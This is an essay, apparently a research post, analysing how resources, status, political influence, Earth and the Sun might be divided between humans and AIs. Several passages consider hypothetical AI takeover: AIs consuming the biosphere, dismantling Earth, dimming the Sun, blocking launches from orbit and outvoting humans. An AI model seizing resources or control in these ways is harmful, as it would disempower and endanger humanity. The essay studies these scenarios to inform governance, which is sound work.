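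Scott Alexander is more relaxed about relying on charity. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Even if a few oligarchs ended up owning everything, Alexander jokes, the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A tenth of a single galaxy of 100 billion stars would provide more than one star for each person alive, but relying on such gifts requires the right people to become rich and keep their promises.

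A guarantee for each person would be safer than a share for humanity as a whole. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. They see a weaker but still plausible case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, and an even weaker one for giving present-day humanity about 10% of the total, spread widely. A quadrillionth of the reachable universe's starlight is about 100,000 times the Sun's output. Giving 8 billion people that much each would take less than 0.001% of the total, under a tenth of what policy C sets aside for humans.

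## Goods whose value depends on rank

Even if everyone were guaranteed a fortune, some wants would go unmet, because some goods are worth having only if other people have less of them. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to feel superior to others. He thought growth could meet those needs within about a century, but that the desire to feel superior might be insatiable.

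A *positional good* is a good whose value depends on how much of it one has compared with others. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He observed that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. Similarly, a university degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants lack one, so it helps each graduate less as more people graduate.

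The economist Robert Frank treats the importance of rank as a matter of degree. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house when their neighbours have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday when others get six rather than two weeks when others get one, which suggests that rank matters more for houses than for holidays.

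Status is positional by definition, since nobody can rank above others unless someone ranks below. People may enjoy owning goods that exist in fixed numbers, such as original paintings and the best building sites, without thinking about rank, but only a few people can own them, and the highest bidders usually get them. Earth is scarce in the same way. Influence over collective decisions is positional because a vote counts only in relation to other votes, so giving every voter a thousand extra votes would give nobody more say.

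### Why growth does not help

Suppose a person's welfare is *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*), where *c* is the resources they have and *x* is their share of the total. If the total grows while the shares stay the same, *c* and *f*(*c*) rise, but *g*(*x*) doesn't change. A person with a tiny share has a low *g*(*x*) however large the total becomes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rivals should settle for a smaller fraction of resources if this helps the world reach abundance safely, because a small share of an enormous total could be more than they would expect to win by competing. This is a good argument about goods valued for their absolute amount, but it doesn't apply to goods whose value depends on rank. For example, a country that gave up half its voting power in a world council would not get it back when the world became richer.

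How much this matters depends on the shape of *f*. If *f* levels off quickly, as 1 − 1/*c* does, having all of the Sun's output instead of 0.01% of it adds less than a billionth to welfare. If the same person also cares about their share, with *g*(*x*) = 0.01*x*, the larger share adds about 0.01, almost all of it from the positional term. So the better a small share satisfies people's other wants, the more the remaining stakes depend on rank.

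A logarithmic curve gives a milder result. Let welfare be log10(*c*) + *w* log10(*x*), where *w* is the weight people put on relative position. For simplicity, this example treats humans as one group and compares them with everyone, including AIs. Humans hold everything today, so *x* is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With 0.01% of the Sun's output, humans would have 2 billion times today's resources. That would raise their welfare by about 9.3, while their lower position would reduce it by 4*w*, so they would be better off than today if *w* was below about 2.3. However, getting all of the Sun's output instead of 0.01% would raise their welfare by 4 + 4*w*, compared with 4 if they cared only about consumption.

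Goods in fixed supply need a different model, because people can trade them. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, studies an economy with a cheap automated good, a good in fixed supply, and everything else. Once demand for the automated good has levelled off, each party's share of the fixed good is

(1 − δ)*μ* + δ*ε*,

where *μ* is its share of the purchasing power left after buying automated goods, *ε* is the fraction of the fixed good that it owns, and δ is the fraction of remaining spending that goes on the fixed good. Total output doesn't appear in the formula.

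Suppose AIs wanted the fixed good as much as humans did, δ was one half, and humans had 0.01% of the purchasing power. Humans would use only 0.005% of the good if they owned none of it, but about half if they owned all of it. In the second case, they would willingly rent the rest to AIs and be richer for it. In this model, owning scarce things before AIs become rich protects humans much better than general abundance does.

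Song shows that as automated goods get cheaper, the price of a good in fixed supply rises only if total spending on the automated goods falls. If people buy so many more automated goods that they spend more on them in total, they have less left to bid for the fixed good, and its price falls.

### How much people care about relative income

The weight *w* is partly an empirical question. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between having twice as much as others and having double that amount but less than everyone else. For example, they could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred the lower income with the higher rank.

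We can put this into the logarithmic formula by letting *x* be one's income divided by other people's. The second world doubles income but cuts relative income to a quarter, so someone with a *w* of one half would be indifferent between the two worlds. The answers split almost evenly, so the typical respondent's *w* was about one half. At this weight, having all of the Sun's output rather than 0.01% of it would be worth 6 instead of 4, if people counted AIs among the "others".

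Rank may also matter more to people who have more. One survey asked people to choose between a high rank and a low rank with twice the pay. When the salaries were $50,000 and $100,000, 33% chose the high rank. When they were $200,000 and $400,000, 48% did. We would expect this if the value of ordinary consumption levels off. But the answers were hypothetical, and a fourfold difference in pay is a weak guide to how people would choose with billions of times today's resources.

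Later surveys found that rank matters more for some goods than others. *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias post, quotes a study by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, which surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional, but leisure and car safety were not. An earlier study by Alpizar and colleagues found that relative position mattered less for holidays and insurance than for houses and cars, but still mattered considerably. An AI with far more leisure or safety than any human would therefore probably cause less envy than one with a far grander house.

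Other researchers use people's reported happiness instead of hypothetical choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer matched an American survey, which interviewed the same people twice, to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this would make *w* very large, and raising everyone's income together would barely increase happiness.

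However, the result depends on how close the neighbours live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found in Gallup surveys that higher incomes in a person's own postal district were associated with greater well-being, while higher incomes across the wider metropolitan area were associated with lower well-being. Rich people nearby may pay for good schools and parks, which could outweigh any envy. AIs that shared their output with humans might benefit them in the same way.

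The longest dispute is over whether whole countries become happier as they grow richer. If only rank mattered, the rich would be happier than the poor, but a country would not become happier as everyone in it grew richer. The economist Richard Easterlin reported this pattern, now called the Easterlin paradox, in 1974. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O’Connor, 2020) tested it on 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, and on 96 countries with about 14 years. It found no significant link in either set between long-run growth in income and in happiness. It estimated that growing one percentage point faster would take 500 to 1,000 years to raise a country's happiness by one point on a ten-point scale.

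Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare how much happiness rises with the logarithm of income among people in one country, between countries, and within countries over time. If people compared themselves mainly with their compatriots, income should matter much more within countries than between them. Stevenson and Wolfers find similar slopes, which implies a *w* near zero, and no income beyond which countries stop getting happier. Their estimates over time, which bear most directly on growth, are much less certain than the others.

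Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out formerly communist countries whose surveys began after their economies had collapsed, because recovery from a slump temporarily raises happiness. When they include these countries, they find a significant link between income growth and happiness. Wolfers replies in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again* that the link remains without them. Brookings' *More on the Easterlin Paradox* objects that Stevenson and Wolfers rely mainly on a question that asks people to compare their lives with the best life they can imagine, which may reflect income more strongly than a plain question about satisfaction does.

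In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) defends the original finding for poor countries too. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. But in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) suspect that people change how they use the scale. As life improves, someone might need to feel better than before to call their life a seven out of ten. Prati and Senik correct for this by comparing how satisfied people say they used to be with what people said at the time. They find that American well-being rose roughly in line with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. They concede that nobody has separated this explanation from the possibility that people got used to being richer.

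These explanations have different implications for the division of resources between humans and AI. If people get used to whatever they have, their satisfaction with a large human share would fade just as it would with a small one. If people rate their lives by a stricter standard as they become happier, a small share might make them much happier than their ratings suggest. Only the explanation based on comparison with others makes the size of the human share matter more, and only if people compare themselves with AIs.

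### Whether people would compare themselves with AIs

None of these studies asked people to compare themselves with machines. Even among humans, people seem to compare themselves with only a few others. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020) had people choose between income distributions for groups of seven or more in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*. They found that people paid most attention to the person just above them and to those at the very top and bottom. An AI at the top of the distribution might therefore bother people even if they ignored most other AIs.

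Chess is a real example. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs are now far stronger than any human. People still compete for the world title, and the winner is still famous. Only humans can enter, so a program cannot take anyone's place. But this doesn't reassure everyone. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, explaining that he could never be the best while an unbeatable machine existed.

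Scientific priority is harder to protect. If an AI makes a discovery first, no rule can make a human the first to discover it. People could award prizes for the first proof that a human finds unaided, but that wouldn't satisfy the many scientists who want to learn something nobody knew before. AIs could leave some problems for humans, but every capable AI would have to hold back, and anyone who needed the answers would have to wait.

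Competition for a famous painting depends on whether AIs want it. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no use for a Vermeer except as a few grams of material, so humans would bid only against one another. An AI with human-like tastes, or one that collected human art, could outbid every human. If it did, people would lose the painting whether or not they saw the AI as a social rival.

Human attention is limited because people are awake for only about sixteen hours a day. Musicians and writers who want a human audience would compete for those hours with every AI that could entertain people. AIs could also supply attention, and a novelist might have a million AI readers, each able to discuss every chapter. Some authors would be delighted, but others would care only about being read by people.

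A constitution could reserve seats in a legislature for humans, much as a chess title can be reserved for them. But people usually want a seat for what they can decide with it, and reserving the seats wouldn't determine how much the legislature controls.

### Keeping some ranks for humans

Where exclusion works, humans could compare themselves only with each other and ignore what AIs achieve. The size of the human share would then make no difference to status, because if all humans became a thousand times richer, their ranks would stay the same. On this view, the argument from abundance is right about status, although a larger share would not help anyone who is unhappy near the bottom.

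People could rank themselves separately from AIs only if the boundary between the two were clear, and uploads would blur it. An upload might remember growing up and have human friends and relatives, but think thousands of times faster than they do. It would be odd for its brother to treat it as irrelevant to his own rank, as he would a chess program. People who edited their own minds or bodies would also blur the boundary. AIs might also enter people's comparison groups gradually, as colleagues and companions. Luttmer found that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who spent more time with their neighbours.

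Humans could also keep an economic role by producing goods that buyers value because a human made them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "status games economy" in which proof that a human took part becomes a luxury, because nobody can mass-produce human work.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Alex Imas's *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes a study in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more, apparently because they felt an AI could always produce more. Imas expects that, as automated goods become cheap, people in rich countries will spend a growing share of their income on teachers, therapists, artists and others whose human presence is part of what they sell.

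However, an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász suggests a limit to what such markets can do for everyone. People were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. If part of a good's value comes from other people's exclusion, no amount of production can give that part to everybody. Human performers and craftspeople can earn money in a human-only market, but the customers are still competing for things that most of them won't get.

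More people can rank highly if they compare themselves with others in small groups. One commenter on *Post scarcity is bullshit*, a LessWrong post, argues that worldwide competition for status is very recent. For most of history people cared about their standing among family, friends and neighbours, and the commenter thinks they could do so again without missing much. If 8 billion people formed groups of a hundred, there would be 80 million first places. Someone who belonged to a hundred such groups, and whose rank in each was unrelated to their rank in the others, would on average come first in one.

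People can do this only if they care about the groups in which they do well. Being the best baker in the village is satisfying for someone who wants to impress the villagers, but less so for someone who wants to be the best baker in the world. Still, many people are already content with local standing, and an AI that baked better need not spoil it for them. Small groups and human-only contests seem likely to provide enough ordinary status for most people, though not for someone like Lee Sedol.

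### Influence over shared decisions

These remedies work much less well for political influence. An AI that doesn't care about human esteem loses nothing by leaving chess titles to humans, but control over decisions is useful for nearly any goal. An AI might therefore compete for influence even if it had no interest in status.

If AIs could vote and outnumbered humans ten thousand to one, humans would have about 0.01% of the votes. Even if they all voted together, they could change a majority decision only when the AIs were almost evenly divided. Barring AIs from voting would formally solve this, but if AIs owned nearly everything and did nearly all the work, an all-human parliament could control them only if they obeyed it. Its members would also depend on AIs to draft laws and predict their effects, so AIs might shape most decisions even if they couldn't vote.

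Just as people can gain status within a small group, humans could hold political power locally by running their own towns, planets or star systems while AIs governed the rest. They would keep a say over schools, streets and local customs, which may be all that many people want. Local self-government would not help with decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to dismantle the Sun or which weapons to allow, because people can't ignore a law that applies to them the way they can ignore a better chess player. It also would not satisfy people who care how AIs use distant galaxies or treat the minds living there.

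*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses this kind of loss. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what humans can. The essay focuses less on inequality between humans than on humanity's collective position, the potential for social change and people's ability to shape events, none of which a guaranteed income would restore.

Hardly anyone has much influence now. An equal say among 8 billion people is so small that a person who lost only their own share would notice no difference in their life. But people also benefit when decisions are made by others who have similar needs and can be persuaded. A voter whose vote never changed a result could still be much worse off if the whole electorate lost control.

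Influence also doesn't have to follow wealth. A constitution could give humans 0.01% of the resources and half the votes, or a veto over a few important decisions. Humans who care about both wealth and influence would lose less this way than if they got 0.01% of each. But a veto works only as long as AIs respect it, and humans may need some kind of influence even to keep their property.

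## Earth, the Sun and the space near them

The location of a share can matter as much as its size, and for humans nothing else could replace Earth. It has the only known life, which evolved over about four billion years, and all of human history happened there. Engineers might one day build a space habitat with forests and rivers, but it wouldn't contain Jerusalem or the Amazon. Distance also matters because it delays communication. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and 4.2 years to reach the nearest other star. Someone on Earth could have a slightly awkward conversation with a friend on the Moon, but could only exchange messages with one on Mars.

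AIs would have different reasons to prefer nearby resources. Their first factories, power stations and launch sites would be on Earth, because humans build them there. After that, the most attractive object might be the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that it has 99.8% of the Solar System's mass. Nearly all the matter within four light-years is therefore in the Sun, and humans depend on its light.

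### Earth's surface and the nearby rock

An AI might want Earth's living matter as fuel. *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates, roughly and from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight there for a day. That seems about right for land. All living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about 2 × 10^22 joules.

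This equals about thirty years of humanity's energy use, so it could matter to an AI that was just starting to build. But Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in about thirty hours, and the Sun emits it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In a session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky described the motive as a head start, saying that an AI could colonize the universe slightly earlier if it consumed the energy on Earth's surface on its way out.

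Rock is easier to get from smaller bodies than from Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about 22 times as much as from the Moon and seven times as much as from Mercury. Small asteroids have almost no gravity, but the whole asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. Mercury has much more material than the belt, and each square metre there gets nearly seven times as much sunlight as at Earth's distance.

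An AI with machines already in space would therefore have good reason to leave Earth's rock until last. It might still eventually use that rock, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. In principle, the Sun puts out enough energy in a week to take the whole planet apart.

People care about some of these bodies much more than others. Few would miss Mercury, but the Moon drives the tides and has a place in nearly every culture. A division that gave AIs Mercury and the asteroids and left the Moon alone would take away little that humans value now.

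### Low orbits in 2026

Competition for low orbits has already begun, though so far only among companies and governments. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Only about 15,000 active satellites were in orbit in May 2026. SpaceX must launch the first of the new satellites by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Each would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

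Other companies have similar plans. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists proposals for 88,000 satellites from Starcloud, 51,600 from Blue Origin and 2,800 from a Chinese group. Space appeals to them because a solar panel in the right orbit is almost never in shadow and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

The plans may still produce little. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that orbital data centres would cost about the same as those on Earth if launch prices fell from today's level of about $1,500 per kilogram to about $100. It forecasts that, unless AI transforms the economy first, they will provide no meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could provide much of the new capacity in the decade after that.

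Safety rules written for single satellites work badly at this scale. Shi and Christensen give the example that removing 99% of a million satellites at the end of their lives would still leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit. A collision risk of one in a thousand per satellite would mean about a thousand collisions. They also note that the licensing process focuses on radio interference, so it may miss physical crowding, especially when satellites communicate by laser. The FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

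### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on who may own any of this. According to The Space Review, it calls space the "province of all mankind", bars nations from appropriating it, and presumes that states are responsible for what happens there. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly stop a company from mining an asteroid and keeping the metal. American law has recognised this kind of ownership since 2015, although some lawyers consider it a form of the appropriation that the treaty bans. The treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests, and to consult others before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. But it doesn't limit how many satellites one operator may launch or how much sunlight they may collect,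 so an operator could fill an orbit without claiming to own it.

The treaty also assumes that states can control what they are responsible for. In an interview reproduced by Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined companies sending small "seed colonies" of robots to the asteroid belt to build factories and copies of themselves. He asked what would happen if a company went out of business and left its robots behind. Under the treaty, its home state would still be responsible for the robots, but might have no way to control them.

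New rules might be easier to agree on before they affect anyone's business. *how to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says agreement may be most feasible on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the Solar System. Agreement may therefore be harder to reach on the space near Earth, where companies have already made plans and raised money.

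### Sunlight and the Sun's own matter

Solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is could harm Earth by blocking its sunlight. Losing 3% of that light would eventually cool Earth by five or six degrees, about as much as in the last ice age. Infrared heat from the collectors could make up for some of the lost warmth, but it couldn't replace the visible light that plants need.

An AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. Earth catches only a tiny part of the Sun's light, but the gap would have to be large because the Sun is a disc in Earth's sky. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km wide to let through light from the whole disc, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon. It would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors might turn edge-on as they crossed the gap, and others farther out could catch the light that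 missed Earth.

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but they would radiate heat back towards it. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a large complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 degrees. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would be a compromise, capturing 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than three degrees. Even then, Earth would depend on equipment to control its temperature. A swarm at Saturn's distance would be cooler and warm Earth less, but covering the same fraction of the sky would take about twenty times as much material.

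An AI that planned far enough ahead might enclose the Sun to conserve its fuel. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) calculates that a shell which reflected all of the Sun's light back would make the Sun swell and its centre cool, so the Sun would burn its fuel more slowly and last much longer. Earth would be either in the dark outside the shell or far too hot inside it.

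Removing matter from the Sun would also make it last longer. SC2_Alexandros (2025), in a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the rule of thumb that a star's brightness is proportional to its mass to the power of 3.5. Halving a star's mass would make it about 11 times dimmer and nearly six times longer-lived. By the same rule, removing 3% of the Sun's mass would dim it by about 10%, which might be enough to freeze the oceans.

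This could not happen quickly by accident. Three percent of the Sun is about 10,000 times the mass of Earth, and lifting that much off the Sun's surface would take about a million years of the Sun's entire energy output. But fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases over 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it off the Sun, so an AI with enough fusion reactors could remove the material much faster.

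SC2_Alexandros argues that even an AI with the goal of making humanity last as long as possible would dim the Sun and freeze Earth. This seems too strong, because an AI that cared about people's wish to live on Earth could take its extra fuel from other stars. Removing a little mass from the Sun very slowly might even help, since the Sun is gradually getting brighter and will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Keeping Earth habitable for longer than that will require altering the Sun, shading the planet or moving it.

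### Earth for humans, space for AIs

Dividing territory is one way to settle all these conflicts together. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose keeping Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and rearranging the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They trace the idea to science fiction and to Moravec's *Robot* (1998), which suggests leaving Earth to ordinary humans while AIs and enhanced humans pursue their goals elsewhere. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, by contrast, AIs take Earth and the inner Solar System while humans move outwards.

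Baum and Owe see their proposal as a moral compromise. People who want to preserve life as it is would keep nearly everything they know, while people who want to create as much value as possible would get nearly all of the cosmos. The proposal is also a hedge, because Earth would still be there if the second project failed and filled space with something worthless. *Sanctuary for Humans* adds that people might think more clearly about the rest of space if they knew they could keep Earth or the Solar System forever, because no answer would threaten their lives. Both proposals assume that humans will make the decision, but if AIs make it, the same division would be a concession by AIs to humans.

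The location of the boundary makes an enormous difference.

| What humans keep | Power available, as a multiple of present use | Time for a signal to reach the boundary | What others would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 10,000 | almost none | Orbits, the Moon and the Sun |
| Everything out to the Moon's orbit | 30 million | 1.3 seconds | The Sun and the space between it and Earth |
| The Solar System out to Neptune | 19 trillion | 4 hours | The other stars |
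| The Milky Way | 2 × 10^24 | up to about 75,000 years | The other galaxies |

Baum and Owe say that preserving even the Solar System or the whole Milky Way would still leave almost everything else available. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reserves the Milky Way. But most people picture reserving only Earth, and that option has the most weaknesses.

The first weakness is that whoever controls the orbits can decide what leaves the ground, because a rocket is easy to see and has to climb for several minutes. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether someone could trap everyone else on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. At present, debris would destroy about one launch in two million. Even after a very severe chain of accidental collisions, more than three-quarters of launches would get through, because a rocket crosses the dangerous region in about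 eight minutes.

Deliberately blocking launches with debris would be hard. It might take around a million tonnes of debris in the most harmful sizes, and better shielding could defeat it. But Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* warns that better methods may exist, since armed forces already study how to shoot down missiles as they climb. An AI with weapons in orbit could probably block launches without debris. SpaceX, which also develops advanced AI, has an advantage today because its Starship is the only rocket on track to make launches cheap enough for large orbital data centres.

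Industry outside a boundary drawn around Earth could still harm the biosphere by changing the planet's sunlight, deflecting asteroids towards it or letting debris fall into the atmosphere. Burning up old satellites is a small example of the last. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere as the large satellite constellations already planned, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

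Baum and Owe compare a preserved Earth to a wildlife preserve, and both can be damaged from outside. A dam upstream of a protected wetland, for example, can dry it out. An agreement to leave Earth to humans would have to specify how much light, heat and debris could reach it, and humans would need instruments in space to check.

Leaving would be difficult under any of these divisions. Baum and Owe accept that Earth's life would have no chance to expand beyond its region. Humans might travel through AI territory as guests, but they might find nowhere to settle. Even a generous regime might restrict them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent enforcer to protect property and prevent extreme suffering. Human settlers could then leave, but they would always be supervised.

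Some people would gladly accept having only Earth, and biological humans are badly suited to space, as Moravec argues in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. But their descendants might want to leave, and they could live on Earth for only about a billion years without help from whoever controlled the Sun.

### Whether Earth is an easy concession

An AI could find Earth easy to give up, because the things that make it irreplaceable to humans may not matter to an AI. An AI that wants only computing power has no special attachment to the Amazon and can get energy and metal elsewhere. Humans and such an AI can therefore each have what they want most. *Sanctuary for Humans* calls one star system a small sacrifice when the reachable universe could contain a septillion (10^24) of them. An AI that did value Earth's history or its living things would have a reason to preserve the planet, though not necessarily to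 let humans run it.

This reply works well for Earth's surface after an AI has moved its industry into space. It is weaker early on, when all the factories are on Earth, and weaker for the Sun, which both sides want. If an AI gave humans the whole Solar System, it would have to do its early building around other stars, years of travel away. Apart from resources, an AI might also want control over Earth because humans could build a rival AI there. It might then leave the forests and cities alone but insist on inspecting every laboratory.

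## What leaving humans a share would cost an AI

How much an AI would give up depends on what it leaves to humans. It could store scans of their brains, run those scans as uploads, house living people in shelters, leave Earth intact, or hand over the whole Solar System. The third premise of the argument from abundance is that the AI would give up only a negligible fraction of what it could otherwise have. Each option would require it to forgo some sunlight, provide upkeep, lose time and accept risk.

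A patient and secure AI gives up the least by leaving humans a share. A patient AI values a star it reaches in a billion years as much as one it reaches next year. A secure AI has no rivals and nothing to fear from humans.

### Sunlight for Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for Earth would lose an AI only the share of sunlight that Earth catches, about 4.5 parts in ten billion. This is the smallest possible loss. At Mercury's distance, a gap that let light from the Sun's whole disc reach Earth would be 860,000 km wide. It would take up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the swarm's area, or 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, though collectors farther out could recover nearly all the extra light.

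Keeping the gap in the solar collectors lined up with Earth would take constant work. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance would circle the Sun every 88 days, so they would keep moving into the gap and would have to clear it each time.

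A cruder design would keep a whole ring open all year, along the plane of Earth's orbit. To let through light from the Sun's whole disc, the ring would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere, compared with 0.004% if the Sun were a point. Collectors in ordinary orbits would pass through the ring, because every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane or lies in it. But they could turn edge-on to the Sun at each crossing, without having to track Earth.

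Waste heat is a harder problem than leaving a hole in the swarm for sunlight. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would eventually radiate nearly all the energy it captured, so Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Sunlight through the hole would bring the total to twice the normal amount. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so Earth would warm by roughly 50 degrees.

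The AI would therefore have to steer the heat elsewhere. A flat radiator emits almost no heat edge-on, so radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send most of their heat above and below the planet. This seems possible, though it would complicate the whole swarm. Peters proposes a partial swarm beyond Earth's orbit, which would avoid the worst of the heating but collect only 4% of the Sun's power and still need 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

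A patient AI would give up little by leaving humans even the Sun's entire output, which is about one part in 10^20 of the starlight within reach.

### Keeping people fed and housed

Human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output. That covers only the energy in food. Crops typically store about 1% of the light that falls on them, so growing the food under lamps might take 80 terawatts. Humanity's present energy use would bring the total to about 100 terawatts, still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Shelters weighing 400 tonnes per person would take about half a billionth of Earth's mass.

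Running people as uploads might not save much power. Bostrom estimates that a star could support 10^25 simulated people, which is 38 watts each, compared with 100 watts for a human body, although better hardware might need far less.

Storing brain scans would take far fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg consider 100 terabytes a reasonable estimate of the data needed to record the connections in a human brain. The densest storage they consider is a diamond that uses two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros. About 130 grams of it could hold scans of all 8 billion people. But in a discussion of Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt agrees with a commenter that a person whose scan never runs again is effectively dead.

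In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes an option that would take even fewer resources. An AI could keep only human genetic data and internet archives and recreate humanity later, with AIs playing the part of the first human society. This might preserve a future for humanity, but everyone alive today would die.

The sacrifice looks larger when measured by what else the AI could do with the same matter. Another commenter on the notes assumes that a person needs about a hundred times their own weight in material to live in minimal comfort. The best computer that physics might allow, built from that material, could perform about 10^39 operations a second. All the computers in the world today would need around 3 billion years to match one second of its work. The material is still a tiny fraction of what the AI would have, but an AI that compares absolute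 amounts might not consider it negligible.

### The cost of delay

For a patient AI, the largest loss from leaving humans a share would probably come from delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year follows from geometry. The radius within reach, now 16.5 billion light-years, shrinks by about one light-year a year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion. A month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of the volume out of reach. The proportion lost is nearly the same for probes travelling at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards.

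Forum discussions sometimes put the loss from a month's delay at about a trillionth of the total. By Ord's figures, the loss is about seventeen times as large, which is still very small.

Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take at most a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, which corresponds to a five-year delay in its expansion. He thinks keeping people alive in shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then carry on. Preserving Earth would delay it longer, but he thinks by less than three years and probably less than one.

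His figure of a trillionth for uploads is harder to defend, because it allows for a delay of less than two days. To scan 8 billion people in that time, an AI would have to scan about 50,000 every second. Greenblatt says in the comments that the AI's main loss from uploading would also be the time spent rounding people up, and that the delay would be comparable to the delay for shelters. Uploading people might therefore save the AI hardly anything compared with sheltering them, unless it could preserve their brains quickly and scan them later.

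Sparing Earth would delay an AI because it would otherwise start there. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says an AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suspected that starting from the Moon and Mercury instead would slow an AI down a great deal.

Exponential growth limits how much an AI would lose by starting with less industry. If industry doubles every *D* months, an AI that starts with 1/*k* as much falls behind by *D* × log2(*k*) months. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, the area of the collectors doubles about 55 times in 31 years, or once every seven months on average. If sparing Earth left the AI with a tenth of the industry it would otherwise have had, it would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take about two years. It would lose 4 × 10^-10 of the reachable universe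 through that delay. Starting with a thousandth of the industry would delay it by less than six years.

The AI could still keep some of its industry on Earth. It could use nearly a hundred times as much energy there as humanity does now before the waste heat alone warmed the planet by one degree.

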